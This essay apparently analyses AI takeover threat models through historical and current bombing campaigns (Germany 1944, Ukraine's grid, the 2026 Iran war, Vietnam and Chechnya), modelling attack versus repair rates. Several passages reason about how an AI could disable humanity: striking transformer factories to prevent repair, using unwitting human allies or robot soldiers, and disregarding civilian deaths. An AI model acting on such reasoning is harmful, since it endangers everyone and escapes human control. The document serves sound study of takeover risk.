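By late 1944 Germany had used up much of its slack. A factory owner who lost a machine in 1942 might find an idle one nearby, but after two more years of mobilisation and bombing that was much less likely. Harrison and Voth add that new construction had at first relied on resources diverted from civilians, who had less left to give up by late 1944.

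The attacks had also become much heavier. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, compared with 150,700 in the whole of 1943. They needed so many bombs partly because they missed so often. Only about a fifth of the bombs the Americans aimed at precise targets fell within a thousand feet of the aiming point.

Heavier attacks were possible because the Allies controlled the air. For most of 1941 and 1942 the British dropped barely 50 tons of bombs for every aircraft they lost. Harrison and Voth's figures show this rising to almost 500 tons by the autumn of 1944. Low losses let the Allies attack the same targets repeatedly, which mattered because the Survey concluded that no indispensable industry stayed out of action after a single attack. A single raid did sometimes put an individual factory out of action for good. One in August 1944 permanently stopped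 production at the Opel plant in Brandenburg, one of the three that made most of Germany's trucks.

Some targets were also easier to work around than others. The Germans could split an aircraft factory into small workshops, but they could not disperse an oil plant or a canal. The workshops depended on the railways to bring their parts together, so dispersal made the later attack on transport more damaging.

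To time a second attack well, the Allies had to know how far repairs had got. *BDA* (Ehlers, 2005), a history of bomb damage assessment, describes how British and American specialists studied photographs of bombed targets and advised the committees that chose the next ones. Ehlers argues that their reports were crucial to the campaigns against oil and transport. The ball-bearing raids show that commanders could be misled when they judged damage by how the ruins looked.

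The electricity system may have been a better target, but the Allies never attacked it as a whole, partly because they believed that engineers could switch power from one region to another. The Survey found that engineers could not do this well enough, and that German officials had feared the Allies would notice. Destroying forty-five large power stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of generating capacity. The Survey's claim that this would have had serious effects is plausible, though nobody tested how quickly the Germans could have repaired the stations or rationed power.

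### Bombing or the ground war?

Historians disagree about how much of Germany's collapse was due to bombing. Richard Overy writes that bombing critically affected the German economy "only during the last months of the war" (quoted in History News Network's review of *The Bombers and the Bombed*). In his view, it "was never a war-winning strategy" (quoted in the Irish Times' *Wreaking havoc from the skies over Europe*). But in an earlier book, quoted by Ehlers, he calls the air offensive one of the decisive elements in the Allied victory. These positions are compatible, since bombing could have been essential to the victory without being enough to win the war alone.

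Phillips Payson O'Brien gives air and sea power much more credit. He argues that they destroyed over half of the Axis powers' equipment before it reached the battlefield, and that battles such as Stalingrad and Kursk did not win the war. A review on From Balloons to Drones reports his calculation that the tanks and other armoured vehicles lost at Kursk amounted to only 0.2 per cent of Germany's arms production in 1943. His argument might also help explain why only a minority of Germany's new fighters seem to have appeared in combat in the summer of 1944, even though the Survey records that Germany accepted 3,375 fighters that September, the most in any month. The Survey suggests that the rest may have been lost on the way to their bases, destroyed on the ground or kept there by a shortage of fuel or pilots, or may have existed only in the official figures.

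O'Brien is right that Germany lost weapons off the battlefield as well as on it, but counting equipment leaves out the men an army loses in battle. In the summer of 1944 the Soviet army destroyed most of Army Group Centre. Tooze puts the German losses at 450,000 men, which Germany could not make up for by building more tanks.

Tooze gives bombing a large role but also stresses the size of the enemy. In 1944 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States built 3.7 times as many combat aircraft as Germany and about three times as many tanks. He also argues that the war economy was disintegrating from within, because enormous military spending eroded the value of money and gave firms less reason to do what the government wanted. Some of the decline that followed the bombing might therefore have happened without it.

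The chapter *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, from the economic history *Castles, Battles, and Bombs*, is more sceptical about bombing. It argues that bombers could attack almost unopposed only from September 1944, when the ground war had essentially been won. Germany's defeat may have been certain by then, but the country was not yet incapacitated, since its armies could still mount a major offensive that December.

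The credit is hard to divide because the air and ground campaigns helped each other. Armies captured the Italian airfields from which American bombers reached southern Germany. Soviet troops cut off Romania's oil, which made the synthetic fuel plants even more important. Lost territory accounted for almost a third of the fall in steel production between July and December 1944. Bombing also helped the armies. Harrison and Voth attribute the German air force's absence from both Normandy and the Soviet offensive of that summer to it. The evidence seems to best support their view of the air and ground wars as a single process of attrition, in which the German economy had to replace what the armies lost while bombing reduced its ability to do so.

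The Survey went further and predicted that the German armies would have had to stop fighting effectively within a few months, even if nobody had invaded Germany itself. The fuel figures make this believable. But the prediction assumes that the bombing would have continued, and by then German armies had been fighting on several fronts for years. At its height the air campaign involved some 28,000 combat aircraft and 1.3 million people, and the Allies lost more than 158,000 airmen. For an AI with only conventional bombs, Germany's collapse suggests that disabling a large industrial country is possible but takes enormous resources, and that bombing might not be enough without an army.

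### A simple model of damage and repair

Leuna's history was a race between bombers and repair crews. A simple equation shows what it takes to win such a race. It is purely illustrative, and the numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from Leuna. Let C be the share of capacity that is working, r the repair rate and a the attack rate:

dC/dt = r(1 − C) − aC

The left side is how fast working capacity changes. Repair restores a fraction r of the missing capacity in each unit of time, and attacks destroy a fraction a of what is working. Capacity settles where the two balance:

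C = r/(r + a)

If factories restore missing capacity at 10 per cent a month and attacks destroy working capacity at the same rate, half of the total capacity will be working in the long run. To hold working capacity at 5 per cent of the total, the attacker's rate of destruction must be 19 times the defender's rate of repair, because attacks destroy a share of the 5 per cent that works while repairs restore a share of the 95 per cent that doesn't.

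| Attack rate divided by repair rate | Capacity left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

The last few per cent are the hardest to remove, because there is less left to hit and more for the repair crews to work on. *The Age of the World Wars* similarly argues that, if nothing else changes, each extra ton of bombs does less additional damage, although better navigation or fighter escorts can make every ton more effective. The chapter also explains why nobody can estimate these effects reliably from the German data. For raids on aircraft factories, there are only forty-three months of observations, and too much else changed during that time.

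The model also shows why bombing had such different effects on ball bearings and fuel. If the army needs only 60 per cent of an industry's capacity, an attacker gains nothing until a exceeds two-thirds of r. If the attacks stop, a falls to zero and capacity starts to recover. At a repair rate of 10 per cent a month, an industry knocked down to 5 per cent of capacity would be back at 50 per cent in about six and a half months. The ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt had four months to recover between attacks, while the fuel plant at Leuna rarely had even four weeks.

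For Leuna to average 9 per cent of capacity, the damage rate a would have to be about ten times the repair rate r. But the repair rate was not constant. In late July the plant recovered from zero to 35 per cent in a week, which implies that workers restored about 6 per cent of the missing capacity each day. After the attack of 7 October it took more than six weeks to reach 28 per cent, which implies less than 1 per cent a day. A small raid on 2 November explains some of the delay, but repeated damage had probably made the plant much harder to repair.

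An attacker who can destroy the means of repair has a much easier task. Suppose that repair itself depends on working capacity, because crews need electricity, transport and spare parts. The equation becomes:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C) − aC

Capacity now settles at 1 − a/r if a is smaller than r, and falls towards zero otherwise. Equal rates of attack and repair, which left half the capacity in the first version, eventually leave none. Recovery after the attacks stop is also slower. An industry at 1 per cent of capacity would take almost seven times as long to recover to 50 per cent as it would with repair crews who did not depend on it. If the attacker eliminates repair altogether (r = 0), lost capacity does not return even without further attacks.

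Germany began to approach this second version when its locomotives ran out of coal, but it never lost the ability to rebuild. Harrison and Voth report that in 1945 West Germany's industrial buildings and machinery were worth 20 per cent more than in 1936, before allowing for wear and age. Much of the equipment had survived but lacked fuel, parts and transport. AI takeover has to be irreversible, so an AI that left people with a working repair system would have to keep attacking or guarding them indefinitely.

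Dispersal lowers the attack rate, a, because each bomb that hits a small workshop destroys a smaller share of the industry. If dispersal cut the attack rate from 19 times the repair rate to 4.75 times, capacity would rise from 5 to about 17 per cent. But the workshops still need to exchange parts. If 80 per cent of them survive but the railways can carry only 24 per cent of the parts they need, most of the surviving workshops will stand idle. Dispersal does much more to protect people's ability to act when each small group can do something useful without the others.

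## Has precision bombing made it possible to keep a country disabled?

Allied bombers had to attack the Leuna fuel plant repeatedly, partly because so many bombs missed. Today's missiles and drones can usually hit a chosen building. In September 2025, 19 Russian drones severely damaged the Trypilska power plant near Kyiv, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). But Russia had already destroyed the plant in the spring of 2024, and Ukraine had rebuilt it. Accurate weapons mean that far fewer are needed to destroy a target, but the attacker may still have to strike again if the target is repaired.

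Two wars still going on in early December 2026 show what accurate weapons can do to a whole country. Russia has been bombing Ukraine's power system since October 2022, and the United States and Israel have been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026. Neither war tests incapacitation alone, because the attackers also wanted concessions.

### Ukraine's power supply

Before 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of dispatchable capacity, from power plants that operators can turn up when people need more electricity. It lost half of that in the first year of the war, but some of the loss came from Russian troops occupying power plants rather than from bombing.

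| Time | Available capacity | Share of pre-war level |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 38 GW | 100% |
| After the first year of war | 19 GW | 50% |
| Spring 2024 | 12 GW | 32% |
| Before winter 2024/25 | 15 GW | 39% |
| October 2025 (expected) | 17.6 GW | 46% |
| Winter 2025/26 | 10.5–12 GW | 28–32% |
| August 2026 | 12 GW | 32% |

The figures up to October 2025 come from the IEA. The range for the following winter comes from *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026). The August figure is the Ukrainian energy minister's, quoted in *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* (Aris, 2026). These figures may not all cover the same plants. Aris's pre-war total of just under 60 GW probably includes wind, solar and plants that seldom ran.

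Since the spring of 2024, attacks and repairs have kept Ukraine at about 30 to 45 per cent of its pre-war capacity. Capacity recovers in the warmer months and falls in the winter. In the summer of 2025 it recovered enough for Ukraine to export more electricity than it imported. Over the following winter, Russia damaged more than 9 GW and repair crews restored more than 4 GW, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine. Starting from 17.6 GW, that would leave roughly 12.6 GW, close to the minister's figure for August. The economy minister, Oleksii Sobolev, said of the damaged capacity, "Much of this was rebuilt, and then attacked and destroyed again" (quoted in Volokita (2026), *Russia has damaged 8.5 GW of power generation since October 2025*).

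Ukraine lost two-thirds of its generating capacity but could still meet more than half of its demand, because it had started with plenty to spare. Demand reached 18 GW in January 2026, and the Razumkov Centre's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in February 2026* (2026) puts available generation at 11 GW, about 61 per cent of that. In February, demand peaked at 16.4 GW, and generation and imports together could cover 75 per cent of it.

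The shortage still caused long blackouts. Stubbe and colleagues report that on 8 February the average region had no power for almost 12 hours. By early March the average had fallen below two hours a day. Some places fared much worse than the average. Troieshchyna, a Kyiv district of 260,000 people, depends on a single high-voltage substation and one heat and power plant. Aris writes that the temperature inside some homes in Kyiv fell to −10°C.

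Russia has since attacked even more heavily. By late November 2026, Ukraine's energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector since September, according to *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (ABC News, 2026). Many hit the substations that carry electricity between regions. *Russia strikes three DTEK power plants* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that an attack on 3 November stopped three power plants from generating. The same attack hit a substation that a nuclear plant relies on, according to *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant* (Culverwell, 2026).

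Repeat Russian strikes were damaging Ukraine's power equipment before crews could finish repairing it, Mukhina reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (2026). Repairs around Kyiv were taking four days, she writes in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (2026). Most regions were due to have scheduled power cuts around the clock on 6 December, according to the news agency Ukrinform (2026).

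Even if the heavy strikes stopped, the shortage would probably last for months. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian research organisation, forecasts that 11 to 12 per cent of demand will go unmet this winter even without major new attacks, and that the gap at peak times could reach 6.7 GW. Izvestia Ukraine (2026) reports this forecast and a more hopeful one from Andrii Herus, chair of the parliamentary energy committee, who thinks Ukraine could have electricity to spare by March or April.

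### Short of power but still fighting

Ukraine could still fight through all of this. President Zelensky said, according to ABC News, that Ukrainian strikes had disabled more than half of Russia's oil-refining capacity. He has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but a country that can hit its opponent's refineries week after week is not incapacitated by Pape's standard. The power cuts help explain how Ukraine can do this, since households lose electricity in order to save it for essential facilities.

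A government can therefore still organise resistance when its grid is in terrible condition. To disable the Ukrainian state by cutting off its electricity, an attacker would have to remove more supply than civilians use, and then overcome the generators and batteries that important users have bought.

Russia has not always tried to keep Ukraine disabled. Stubbe and colleagues think it at first avoided destroying power plants because it hoped to occupy the country and restore the power supply quickly. It attacked the high-voltage grid instead. From the winter of 2023/24 it also systematically attacked turbines and boilers, which take longer to replace. In 2025/26 it concentrated on the heating and electricity of large cities, seemingly to cause a humanitarian crisis. In Pape's terms, this looks more like punishment than an attempt to disable the army.

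The Ukrainian record may therefore understate what Russia's weapons could do if Russia used them only to incapacitate. But an AI that still ran on human power grids would have the same reason for restraint that Russia had at the beginning.

### What kept the grid running?

The grid never collapsed completely and stayed connected to the European one. Several things helped, but only some are easy to measure.

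| Source of resilience | Measured contribution | Dependence on other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | More than 4 GW restored in winter 2025/26 | Many spare parts |
| Imported electricity | About 1.7 GW on average, December to February | Complete |
| New small generators | About 0.9 GW by March 2026 | Much of the equipment |
| Air defence | Unknown | Patriot and SAMP/T missiles |

Imported electricity is the easiest to measure. Ukraine imported 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours over the three winter months, according to its Ministry of Energy. That is an average of about 1.7 GW, more than a tenth of what Ukraine could generate. By the end of the winter it could import more, because its neighbours had raised the limit on cross-border flows from 1.7 to 2.45 GW, as The New Voice of Ukraine reported in *Ukraine repairs third of damage done to energy system*.

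The effect of air defence is the hardest to assess, because nobody knows what the missiles that Ukraine shot down would have destroyed. Stubbe and colleagues credit it with protecting the largest transformers and the substations that serve nuclear plants, and so with reducing the risk of a nationwide blackout. This seems likely, since the three nuclear plants that Ukraine still operates provide about half its generating capacity. Concrete shelters also help, but according to Mukhina, only about a third of the transformers had any shielding in November.

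Decentralised generation replaces a few big power sources with many small ones. The IEA argues that wind turbines and small gas plants are more complicated and costly for Russia to attack than large power stations. Ukraine added 762 megawatts of such capacity in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Every Ukrainian power plant has been damaged by Russian strikes*. But that is less than a tenth of the capacity Russia damaged the following winter. Bondarenko (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site Focus that in November 2026 the former head of the national grid company called the programme a virtual failure.

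Small sources of heat and power have mattered more locally than nationally. When Russia destroyed large heat and power plants in Kyiv, the left bank of the Dnipro had serious heating problems, while the right bank coped better because it had many small boiler houses. In the southern city of Mykolaiv, batteries and solar panels kept water pumps running through a blackout of about 12 hours.

Much of Ukraine's decentralised generation still relies on a central network, as the dispersed German aircraft workshops relied on the railways. During 11 days in January, solar panels supplied only about 17 per cent of the electricity that the Mykolaiv pumps used. The rest came from the grid, directly or through the batteries. The system could keep the pumps running through a temporary outage, but it could not have run for long if the grid had never come back. Small gas generators need gas, and Russian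 attacks in October 2025 stopped almost 60 per cent of Ukraine's gas production.

Nearly all the other measures rely on imported equipment. By September 2025 Ukraine had imported batteries worth more than 2.5 billion euros, and generators and engines worth even more. Crews often repaired the transmission grid within hours or days, but they needed spare parts to do so. By mid-January 2026 energy companies had run out of reserve transformers, according to *Request for help from the embassy January 2026*, an appeal for foreign aid. Stubbe and colleagues call spare parts for high-voltage transformers a key bottleneck, because manufacturers take a long time to deliver them even in peacetime.

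If an AI attacked every country at once, humanity would have no outside supplier. Ukraine can buy transformers, electricity and air-defence missiles from countries that nobody is bombing. In a global attack, those countries would need the equipment themselves, and the AI would presumably target transformer factories early to prevent repairs. So Ukraine's ability to hold out is weaker evidence than it seems that humanity could do the same.

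The same comparison also gives some reason for hope, because Russia, a large industrial power, has spent four years failing to disable Ukraine, which has less than 1 per cent of the world's population. An AI would need well over a hundred times Russia's effort to do to everyone what Russia has done to Ukraine, unless the loss of a few bottlenecks would cripple many countries at once.

### Iran after a thousand targets in a day

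The attack on Iran was much faster. The US military uses Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that applies AI to intelligence data to help officers find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

Iran kept fighting after the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of its most senior officials and commanders. Its forces followed a decentralised plan, firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran soon chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as the new supreme leader.

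Iran's air defences did not keep the attackers out, even over Tehran. On 7 May, during a ceasefire, the United States bombed military sites there and in the south of the country. If incapacitation meant being unable to protect one's territory from air attack, Iran would have come close to it.

The missile force survived much better. In November 2026 American intelligence estimated that Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). That was about half or more of its pre-war stock. Intelligence officials had low confidence in the figure but were sure that Iran could do great damage if full-scale war resumed.

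This is partly because Iran had time to rebuild during a ceasefire that lasted, with interruptions, from 8 April to 8 July. The South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026) describes intelligence assessments which suggest that Iran added to its arsenal in the first eight weeks, probably with Russian-made weapons. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) reports that by November Iran was building up its stock again despite the damage to its factories. The November estimate therefore includes both missiles that survived the bombing and those Iran acquired afterwards, so it doesn't measure how many the attackers destroyed.

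A country may also have missiles that it cannot fire. Germany had plenty of tanks in December 1944 but little fuel, and Iran might have more missiles than working launchers. But Iran could still launch some attacks. Ben Ari (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet, reports that it attacked a neighbouring country twice in 48 hours in mid-November, and that damage to American forces in the region had led the United States to move some of them to Israel.

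Iran's nuclear programme shows how hard it can be to tell whether an attack has worked. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and President Trump called the programme "obliterated". In February 2026 he said that Iran had restarted it. In the meantime there were reports that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in an undamaged underground facility, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could not check the bombed sites because Iran refused to let its inspectors in. After the new war began, the American government resumed seeking a nuclear agreement, which suggests that bombing had not removed the need for one.

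### Did Iran concede, and could it still act?

Iran had not conceded the main American demands by early December 2026. Regime change was one of the American government's stated reasons for the war, but the regime had survived. In June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war. It lifted both the American blockade of Iran and Iran's blockade of the strait, so it was a bargain rather than a surrender. The agreement broke down in July after Iran attacked commercial ships. Under Pape's rules this would count as a failure of coercion so far, although the war isn't over.

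Although Iran could not stop its opponents from bombing Tehran, it could still block much of the world's oil from leaving the Gulf, because a few missiles or drones are enough to make a narrow shipping lane too dangerous for tankers. The blockade caused the largest disruption to oil supplies in history.

This kind of power would threaten an AI more than it threatens an air force. Closing a strait or cutting the power line to a data centre is much easier than defeating an army, and a country that has lost control of its airspace may still be able to do either. If the AI depended on vulnerable equipment, it would have to leave people with far less capacity than the United States and Israel left Iran.

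But the Iranian case does not show that an attacker could never keep a country disabled. The Americans and Israelis did not invade, and they stopped the main attack after less than six weeks. Voters disliked the war, which also drove up fuel prices around the world. Without that pressure, an AI might keep attacking and give its opponent no time to restock.

### Finding the target

An accurate missile goes to the place its operator chooses, so it is useless if the target has moved. Iran keeps some missiles in storage and others ready for launch, and American officials admit they have trouble tracking both, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war*. A power plant can't be moved out of danger like a launcher on a lorry, which helps explain why Russia could damage every Ukrainian power plant while Iran kept so many missiles.

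Better AI would probably help a lot with mobile targets. It could search far more satellite images than human analysts can and combine them with intercepted messages. It might also learn where crews tend to hide. But the attacker would still need enough satellites and drones to watch a large country continuously, and would have to get a weapon to a launcher before it moved again. Defenders could also use AI to design decoys or work out when they aren't being watched.

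AI may be able to locate a tunnel from the lorries and spoil heaps outside it, but the main obstacle to destroying buried targets is that bombs can penetrate only a limited depth of rock. An attacker can sometimes collapse the entrances instead, which may trap whatever is inside until somebody digs it out.

### Out-of-date information

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

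Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The cause is therefore still in dispute. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, a more accurate weapon would have hit the same school.

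Speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. If 2 per cent of the entries in a target list are out of date, an air force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day will hit 20 wrong places, and its officers will have had very little time to check each target. At 20 strikes a day, the error rate would be the same, but the officers would have a much better chance of noticing the mistakes.

Better AI could ease this limit more than the others. Software can quickly do the dull work of checking old database entries against recent photographs, and a system that flagged every building with a new playground might prevent another mistake like the one in Minab. If the reports of ignored warnings are correct, though, acting on the flag would still depend on the people in charge. An AI seeking takeover might not care whom it killed by mistake, but a mistaken strike would still waste a weapon and leave the intended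 target standing.

### Checking the damage

Judging bomb damage was already a problem at Schweinfurt in 1943, but it has become easier in some ways. Satellite images of a city's lights at night show whether it has power. Ukraine publishes timetables of its power cuts so that people can plan their day.

Stored weapons and laboratories are much harder to assess, since nothing visible changes when they stop working. After more than eight months of war, the estimate still ranged from 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, a gap as large as many countries' entire arsenals. AI could narrow such a range by making better use of scattered clues, but the attacker would still need to get a person, robot or other sensor inside a tunnel to be confident that it contained nothing dangerous.

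This uncertainty matters more in a takeover than in an ordinary war. The United States can tolerate not knowing whether Iran has 1,500 missiles or 2,500, but an AI that had revealed itself and could not survive a determined counter-attack would need to know about nearly every weapon that could reach it.

### Running out of weapons

By August 2026 the United States had used nearly all of its long-range missiles in the war, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles* (2026). These were among the best weapons of the world's richest military power, and the one medium-sized country it was fighting still had about half of its own missiles. The United States still had other weapons, including bombs that aircraft can drop from closer range.

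Accuracy reduces the number of weapons that an attacker needs for each target. It doesn't remove the need to return after repairs. Suppose that a country has 3,000 installations that an attacker must keep out of action, that one hit disables each of them for a month, and that half of the weapons get past the defences. The attacker then needs:

3,000 ÷ 0.5 = 6,000 weapons a month

Russia could perhaps manage that, since it launched almost 6,900 drones in September 2025. But if crews can repair an installation in four days, as they were doing around Kyiv in November 2026, an attacker would need about 45,000 drones a month. These numbers are illustrative, and an attacker could use fewer drones by targeting equipment that takes much longer to replace, such as large transformers.

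AI could help with that choice, and it might also design cheaper weapons or get more of them past the defences. Cyber-attacks could shut down some equipment without damaging it, though crews can usually restart such equipment sooner than they could replace it. A longer campaign of physical destruction would still need factories, explosives, fuel and time. An AI that had automated the factories could keep an attack going for much longer, so its initial stock of missiles would matter less than how quickly its factories could replace them.

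## Can scattered survivors still resist?

Iran kept many of its missiles because launchers can move and hide. People can too, and they are harder to spot than a lorry. An attacker with accurate weapons can destroy an army that gathers in one place, but fighters who disperse into cities, forests and mountains may outlast the bombing. To undo a takeover, though, the survivors would also have to do something that an AI could neither prevent nor safely ignore.

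### Hammer and anvil

Pape calls the most effective use of air power "hammer and anvil", with aircraft as the hammer and a friendly army as the anvil. If enemy troops mass to stop the army, aircraft can destroy them, but if they spread out to avoid the aircraft, the army can defeat them a few at a time.

Precision weapons made air power much more effective against armies. Air forces once struggled to hit a tank or a command post even with thousands of bombs, but they can now find and destroy large concentrations of troops fairly reliably. Pape considers this the real revolution in air power. He thinks accuracy has added little to attacks on cities and industry, which air forces could already destroy with enough unguided bombs.

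In the Gulf War of 1991, six weeks of air strikes killed more than 30,000 Iraqi soldiers and persuaded another 100,000 to desert. Most of the soldiers Iraq lost this way therefore chose to go home. Soldiers would have much less reason to desert if the attacker killed deserters too, so an AI trying to exterminate humanity might have to use force to remove soldiers whom the Americans could scare into leaving.

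Without ground forces to face, the enemy can scatter and wait. Pape thinks air power is weakest against guerrillas with local support, who do not gather in large groups, need very few supplies and seldom depend on urgent messages. Identifying them among their neighbours from the air is also extremely hard. Aircraft that can circle for longer only partly solve this problem.

An AI that needed human workers would have the same difficulty that air forces have in telling guerrillas from their neighbours. An AI that did not care whom it killed could ignore the distinction, but it would have many more targets and would still have to find people in cellars and forests.

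Scattering also limits what guerrillas can achieve. Pape cites Mao Zedong's account of how an insurgency grows, from hit-and-run attacks to light infantry that can hold territory and finally to conventional war. At each step the fighters have to gather in larger numbers, which makes them easier to bomb. People resisting an AI would have the same problem if they had to storm a well-defended data centre, but not if a few saboteurs with explosives could do enough damage.

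### What could an AI use as an anvil?

An AI might use human soldiers. The United States has repeatedly supplied the aircraft while local forces did most of the fighting on the ground:

- In Bosnia in 1995, 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim troops attacked a Bosnian Serb army half that size while American aircraft bombed its command posts and supply bridges.
- In Afghanistan in 2001, a month of strikes aimed at the Taliban's leaders failed. The Americans then bombed the front lines for the Northern Alliance, an Afghan opposition force, and the lines collapsed within days.
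- In Iraq and Syria, the Iraqi army, Kurdish forces and others drove the Islamic State out of its territory by early 2018 with American air support.

These allies had their own reasons to fight. An AI could seek similar allies by helping one side in an existing war, and the soldiers might not know they were helping an AI. Recruiting people for an open war against humanity would be much harder.

Money does not guarantee reliable ground troops either. The United States gave Afghanistan more than a trillion dollars in aid over twenty years, according to Pape, but in 2021 the Afghan security forces deserted in large numbers and the Taliban took nearly the whole country. An AI's human soldiers might desert too once they understood what they were fighting for.

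A small local force can sometimes be enough to hold a country, however. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack notes that France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, nearly 200,000 troops could not hold it. Mack also writes that most people in Nazi-occupied Europe preferred surrender to resistance until Germany seemed to be losing. Communists, for whom surrender meant death, often led the resistance. The number of soldiers an AI would need therefore depends a great deal on whether people think resistance is worthwhile.

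Robot soldiers would not desert. Lee's doubts about the hands, batteries and reliability of humanoid robots apply to soldiers as well as workers, but a robot that only has to find and kill people needs fewer skills than one that has to maintain a chip factory. Small drones could search buildings and wait outside tunnels, doing some of the work of infantry. They would still need charging, repairs and replacements, so an AI would probably need automated factories or human workers to keep a large robot army going for years.

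An AI with no ground force could still break up armies from the air and stop them from re-forming, but it would have great difficulty clearing a city or guarding thousands of kilometres of power lines. It could be in serious danger if it relied on equipment that people could reach on foot.

### After the conquest

Iraq in 2003 shows how fast hammer and anvil can work. The campaign began with three days of bombing that failed to shock the leadership into surrender. Aircraft then bombed the Republican Guard and other units on the approaches to Baghdad. Most Iraqi troops abandoned their positions, and the Americans took the capital and large parts of the country within about six weeks.

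People can still resist after their government has been disabled. By the standard Pape applies to Germany in 1945, Saddam Hussein's government was incapacitated, because it no longer controlled forces that could seriously impede the invaders. But an insurgency soon began, and American troops were still fighting it years later.

The insurgents could do so much damage partly because the Americans were trying to build a friendly Iraqi state. That state needed police, officials and engineers, whom the insurgents could kill or frighten. An AI whose only goal was to protect its own machines would not have to make a country governable, so it could ignore a great deal of disorder that would ruin an occupation.

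Gaza is a harder case for the view that an attacker can incapacitate resistance, because Israel had ground troops as well as air power, and its opponents were confined to a small strip of land. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel bombed and invaded Gaza, killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and damaged or destroyed most of the buildings. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, armed Hamas members soon reappeared on the streets in areas that Israeli troops had left. An organisation can evidently survive extreme destruction and still control people. But Hamas could not force the Israeli army out of the rest of Gaza, and survivors of an AI takeover would have to do something comparable.

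### Did bombing weaken the Viet Cong?

The most detailed evidence on bombing and insurgents comes from the Vietnam War. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) examines whether bombing near a hamlet helped the government or the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, to control it. The study covers more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets between July and December 1969.

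Their data came from the American military's internal records. American officers stationed in each district regularly answered detailed questionnaires about every hamlet. The study used a rating based on these answers, from 1 for full government control to 5 for full insurgent control. On the day of each mission, pilots reported where they had bombed. The researchers counted a hamlet as bombed if any mission struck within two kilometres of its centre.

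The Americans bombed hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had the same rating in July. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how many were under moderate or full insurgent control in December, depending on whether aircraft had bombed them in September.

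| Control in July | Insurgent-controlled in December, not bombed | Insurgent-controlled in December, bombed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate government | 3% | 8% |
| Contested | 17% | 21% |
| Moderate insurgent | 50% | 61% |
| Full insurgent | 84% | 92% |

In every row, the insurgents did better where bombs had fallen. The difference for contested hamlets is small enough that it could be due to chance. The table leaves out hamlets under full government control because only ten of them were bombed.

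The Americans may have bombed places where the insurgents were about to gain ground anyway, so the researchers matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that were similar in population, wealth, terrain, distance from the border, and earlier control of both the hamlet and its district. Bombing still made a contested hamlet about 9 percentage points more likely to be under insurgent control in December.

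They also tried a method called instrumental variables, using the July and August ratings to predict how much a hamlet would be bombed in September, then checking whether the predicted bombing was associated with more insurgent control in December. They held the September rating constant so that the earlier ratings would not simply measure how strong the insurgents already were.

This second test is less convincing. If the September rating was somewhat inaccurate, the earlier ratings would contain extra information about the insurgents' real strength, and that strength could appear in the results as an effect of bombing. The estimates are also suspiciously large, implying that a single extra mission moved a hamlet more than one step up the five-point scale. The matched comparison gives a more believable figure, though it could still reflect unrecorded differences, such as what ground troops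 were doing nearby.

Kocher and colleagues attribute the result to the incentives that bombing creates. Vietnam-era bombing was too imprecise to hit insurgents and spare their neighbours. If villagers may die whether or not they help the insurgents, staying neutral no longer protects them, and joining may even be safer because fighters are better at hiding.

### Fewer attacks in Chechnya

Indiscriminate violence does not always help insurgents. Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. After the shelling, insurgents made 24 per cent fewer attacks from the shelled villages than the comparison predicted. Lyall suggests that villagers may blame the insurgents for the shelling and press them to stop attacking.

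One study measures insurgent attacks and the other measures insurgent control. Insurgents may make few attacks in a place because they are weak there, or because they control it completely and don't need to fight. Kocher and colleagues therefore think control is the better measure of strength. They also suggest that Chechen insurgents, who were organised locally, had to listen to their neighbours, while the Viet Cong could call on a national organisation for help.

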